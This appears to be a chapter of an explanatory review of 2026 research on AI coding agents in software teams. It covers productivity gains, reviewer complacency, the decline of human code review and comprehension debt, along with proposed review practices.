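In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Most engineers already had Copilot in their editors. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the new tools (confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

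The researchers couldn't observe what adopters would have done without the tools, so they estimated it. They worked out how the output of adopters and of engineers who never used either tool had moved together over the previous 15 months, then used that relationship to project the adopters' output forward. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have.

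The gain lasted for the four months of the study. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of the editor Cursor in open-source projects, where the gain disappeared within about three months. Engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. That figure is less convincing, because engineers with a lot of code to write will both use the agent more and merge more.

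All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they say that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Still, the gain is large for engineers who already had AI tools, and it came from months of real work.

Engineers were more likely to try the agents when their colleagues used them. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. This may be partly because similar people tend to work together, but developers also seem to learn about AI tools from each other, much as they do about other things.

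One senior engineer liked the waiting time: "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". This is a benefit but also a risk, because people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, according to earlier research summarized in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

### Have agents made developers complacent?

Automation complacency would show up as developers checking less after agents join their projects. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looked for this by following 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents began contributing. The agents' contributions come from a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that *AIDev* (2026) describes.

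A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the agents for everything that changed in the meantime. Awan therefore also followed 228 control developers in projects without agent activity and used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group of interest. Here is an example with invented numbers of comments per review:

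| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in projects with agents | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Control developers | 3.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.1 |

The groups can start at different levels, because the method compares only their changes. It assumes that without agents both groups would have changed by the same amount. If so, 0.9 of the drop would have happened anyway, and agents account for the remaining 0.1.

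Awan compared 11 measures in this way. The largest effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. Testing improved a little on all three measures, and coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the control projects. Awan concludes that developers don't reduce their effort when they work with agents, and that the changes in reviews reflect a wider trend.

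The first part of that conclusion is weak evidence about complacency, since people can produce as much as before while checking less. Longer descriptions may not mean more work, since an AI tool can write one in seconds, and they aren't necessarily better. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents' descriptions match the code changes slightly less well than people's do (a similarity of 0.86 against 0.88).

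The evidence on testing is also mixed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) also finds that, within a project, pull requests involving agents change tests more often, but it does not establish whether the tests are good. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no clear rise in testing after open-source projects adopted AI.

That leaves review, the right place to look for complacency. Developers' reviewing did change as the theory predicts, and Awan's argument that agents didn't cause the change depends entirely on the control group.

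### Were the control developers free of AI?

Awan's control projects almost certainly included some AI use. They had no agent activity that left a trace, but a developer can run an agent on a laptop and submit the result under their own name, and completion tools and chat assistants leave no trace in a pull request either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues make this objection to studies of public projects in general, because a "non-adopter" is only someone who left no visible sign of using AI. They cite a 2025 Google report that put the use of AI tools among developers at 90%.

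This matters because two different situations would produce the numbers in the table. In the first, something unrelated to AI, such as a growing backlog, reduces comments by 0.9 per review everywhere, and agents reduce them by another 0.1. In the second, AI reduces comments by 1 per review for each developer who uses it, nothing else changes, and 90% of the control developers use it without being detected. Comments in the control group then fall by 0.9 per review on average, and the estimated effect of AI is again only 0.1.

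AI can affect developers in a control group even if they don't use it, because people who do may send them more code to review. This seems to have happened to maintainers after Copilot's launch.

Awan's result still suggests that visible agents in a project don't make its developers review less carefully than developers elsewhere, who mostly use AI in other ways. Because those developers use AI too, the comparison can't show whether AI as a whole has made reviews less thorough.

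### A company that told its engineers to double their output

He and colleagues identified who used AI from the internal usage records of a medium-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-authored.

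The company reached its target after ten months. Developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the researchers' cautious estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused.

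Review could not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 (relative) |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their percentage, because total pull requests also grew to 3.1 times their earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. There were now 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

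The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without a comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a shortage of time than complacency, because reviewers seem to have put in about as much effort as before on many more changes. Making reviewers more alert would address complacency, but it does little for people who have run out of time.

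He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality from the lost reviews. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings can't rule out a slow decline, because security flaws and tangled code rarely lead anyone to undo a change within weeks. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. By the checking rule, the company may have been right to skip many of these reviews, but its data don't show whether it was.

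The company also shows how a comparison like Awan's can go wrong. The increase in AI-authored code is the obvious reason reviewers ran out of time, and the shortage affected everybody's code. In any given month, a developer's AI-authored pull requests were as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other ones, so comparing the two kinds would suggest that AI had no effect on human review. He and colleagues say that their own comparison of individual developers can't detect the switch to automated reviewers, because it reached everyone at once, so they report the review figures as plain trends. Without a comparison company, we can't be sure that AI caused these trends, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

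### More approvals, fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviewers do become complacent. Using the same AIDev collection as Awan, they followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents between January and July 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

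In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. They seem to have changed their attitude to agents specifically, a shift that Awan's averages could hide.

However, agents improved a lot during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Reviewers may have approved more code because more of it was right. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments counts against this explanation, because reviewers who had come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Consistent with this, reviewers whose approval rate hardly changed wrote as many comments as before. The study shows that people approve more agent code as they gain experience with it,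 but it doesn't show that they inspect the code less closely.

Experience may also change what people pay attention to when they supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking more often, but also interrupt it more often. This looks more like a learned sense of when the agent tends to go wrong than like complacency.

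### Comprehension debt

Reviewers learn what the code does, so a team that skips reviews loses that understanding even if the reviews would have found nothing wrong. Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) traces this use of the term to Ahmad's study of 621 diaries kept by 207 students on software projects. Other writers use "cognitive debt" for much the same thing.

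As with financial debt, the consequences come later. Suppose an agent added the tip calculation, the tests passed and the team merged it without reading it closely. Six months later, accounting wants the restaurant to absorb the leftover cent again. Someone then has to find out where the code handles the cent and what else depends on it, which a person who had written or reviewed the change would know.

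In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), some of Ahmad's students accepted AI code in one round of a project and got stuck when they had to modify it in the next. Professionals sometimes take on comprehension debt knowingly. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes one as saying, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward."

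Developers can delegate a great deal to AI without creating much debt if they still ask questions, run experiments and read the important parts of the code. But a single critical component that nobody understands can be enough to cause trouble.

Much of the debt may also never cause problems. Some teams hand bugs in code they don't understand back to the AI and rerun the tests. Current agents are good at this, and He and colleagues mention a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. But a team that works this way depends on the agent for every repair, and nobody can step in when it fails.

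### Has anyone measured it?

Researchers have measured, on a small scale, how well individuals understand AI-assisted code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java function by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third function, participants only read the description. The researchers then put small errors, such as a reversed condition, into all three functions and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know until then that the experiment was about understanding.

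Participants wrote code significantly faster with the assistant. Afterwards, they searched code they had written themselves about 20% faster than code they had generated with the assistant, and found 11% more of the errors in their own code. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. This fits the Trio study, in which AI users were weakest at debugging.

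The planted-error experiment comes close to measuring d in the checking rule. Suppose the rule's first example, in which a 3-minute check catches 80% of errors, describes someone checking code they wrote themselves. The experiment suggests that the same person checking generated code would catch about 72% of errors and need about 3.75 minutes. The check would then save 4.3 minutes on average instead of 4.8, and its net benefit would shrink from 1.8 minutes to just under 0.6.

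These were single functions that participants had finished minutes earlier, and the assistant was a fairly small model that answered questions in a chat. The gap is probably wider with an agent, since students in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood their programs much less well after using an agent than after using a limited chatbot. It may narrow with time, because people also forget code they wrote themselves.

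A team's understanding of its code is harder to measure than an individual's. Counting how many people have changed each part of a project no longer works well. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI-generated code undermines measures that treat authorship as a sign of knowledge, because the project's history may credit developers with code they never read. Researchers would instead have to ask team members to explain or repair parts of their own system. The evidence so far is mostly testimony. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of what practitioners have written, describes developers who couldn't explain code they had merged and teams in which only one person understood a component.

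### Keeping review effective

Reviewing an agent's code is hard even for people who try. Long before AI, reviewers struggled most with understanding other people's changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers had the same difficulty with agents and sometimes took passing tests as proof that the code was right. But an agent that misunderstands a rounding rule may write a test that repeats its mistake. For example, if its code splits a $10 bill into three payments of $3.33, the test may expect those same amounts and pass.

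Teams could therefore insist that a person read the tests. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) recommends this based on the effects of an older kind of automation, a service that runs a project's tests whenever someone proposes a change. Reviewers in pandas and Spark, two projects with a strong habit of reviewing tests, paid less attention to test code after the service was introduced. This finding doesn't show that requiring a person to read the tests would help, but the rule is easy to try. Another easy rule is to refuse to merge anything until the automatic checks pass. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* that occasional contributors were more likely than core developers to merge agents' work without running those checks.

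Most other advice is about where to focus limited attention. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests asking how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A payment system that five people maintain deserves a careful reading, while a prototype that one person will throw away next week may need only tests. The first question is the L in the checking rule, and the rule leaves out the other two. Osmani and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for review as well as output, and track code that no person reads. All of this advice is sensible, but none of it is based on a trial.

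To counter complacency, Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, having someone else look again after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate compares with the defects found later. They haven't tested these measures either. Showing reviewers the comparison seems the most promising, because they would learn how often the agent is right. The second look could waste time if a reviewer approved thirty changes in a row because all thirty were good.

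Teams can also try to reduce the need for review. The developers Park and colleagues studied, and others whose online discussions they read, put more effort into planning, had other agents check the work, and wrote recurring corrections into files for the agent to read next time. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) offers some evidence that such files help. It reports that among 509 open-source projects that adopted coding agents, quality declined less in the 273 that kept written AI instructions with their code. Those projects were also far more popular and active, so their teams may have been more careful in general.

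Companies already use a second AI to check the work more than any other option, but the limits of this approach are poorly known. Copilot missed several flaws when Mousavi and colleagues had it review its own programs. Automated review also doesn't help the team understand the code, so it can reduce bugs while comprehension debt grows.

Oertel and colleagues describe two small experiments that examined understanding directly. In one, with 16 people, an interface that drew an agent's project as a graph helped participants see how the project's components were related. In the other, with 15 people, those who more often verified the assistant's work understood the code better, though they may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

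A second human reader would address both problems, but often there isn't one. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 pull requests by agents from May to July 2025 and found that usually a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing, so the rest of the project never saw the code. Two people could read an agent's change together, as Böckeler's advice to use assistants within a human pair suggests. At a company where each reviewer already has twice as many changes to read, they would have time to do this only for the code that matters most.

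A company could use Oertel and colleagues' method to find out which of these practices work. It could plant known errors in a sample of changes, make sure none reach customers, and count how many its reviewers catch with and without a given practice. The count would also give the company its own value for d, which it needs to decide how much review is worth paying for.
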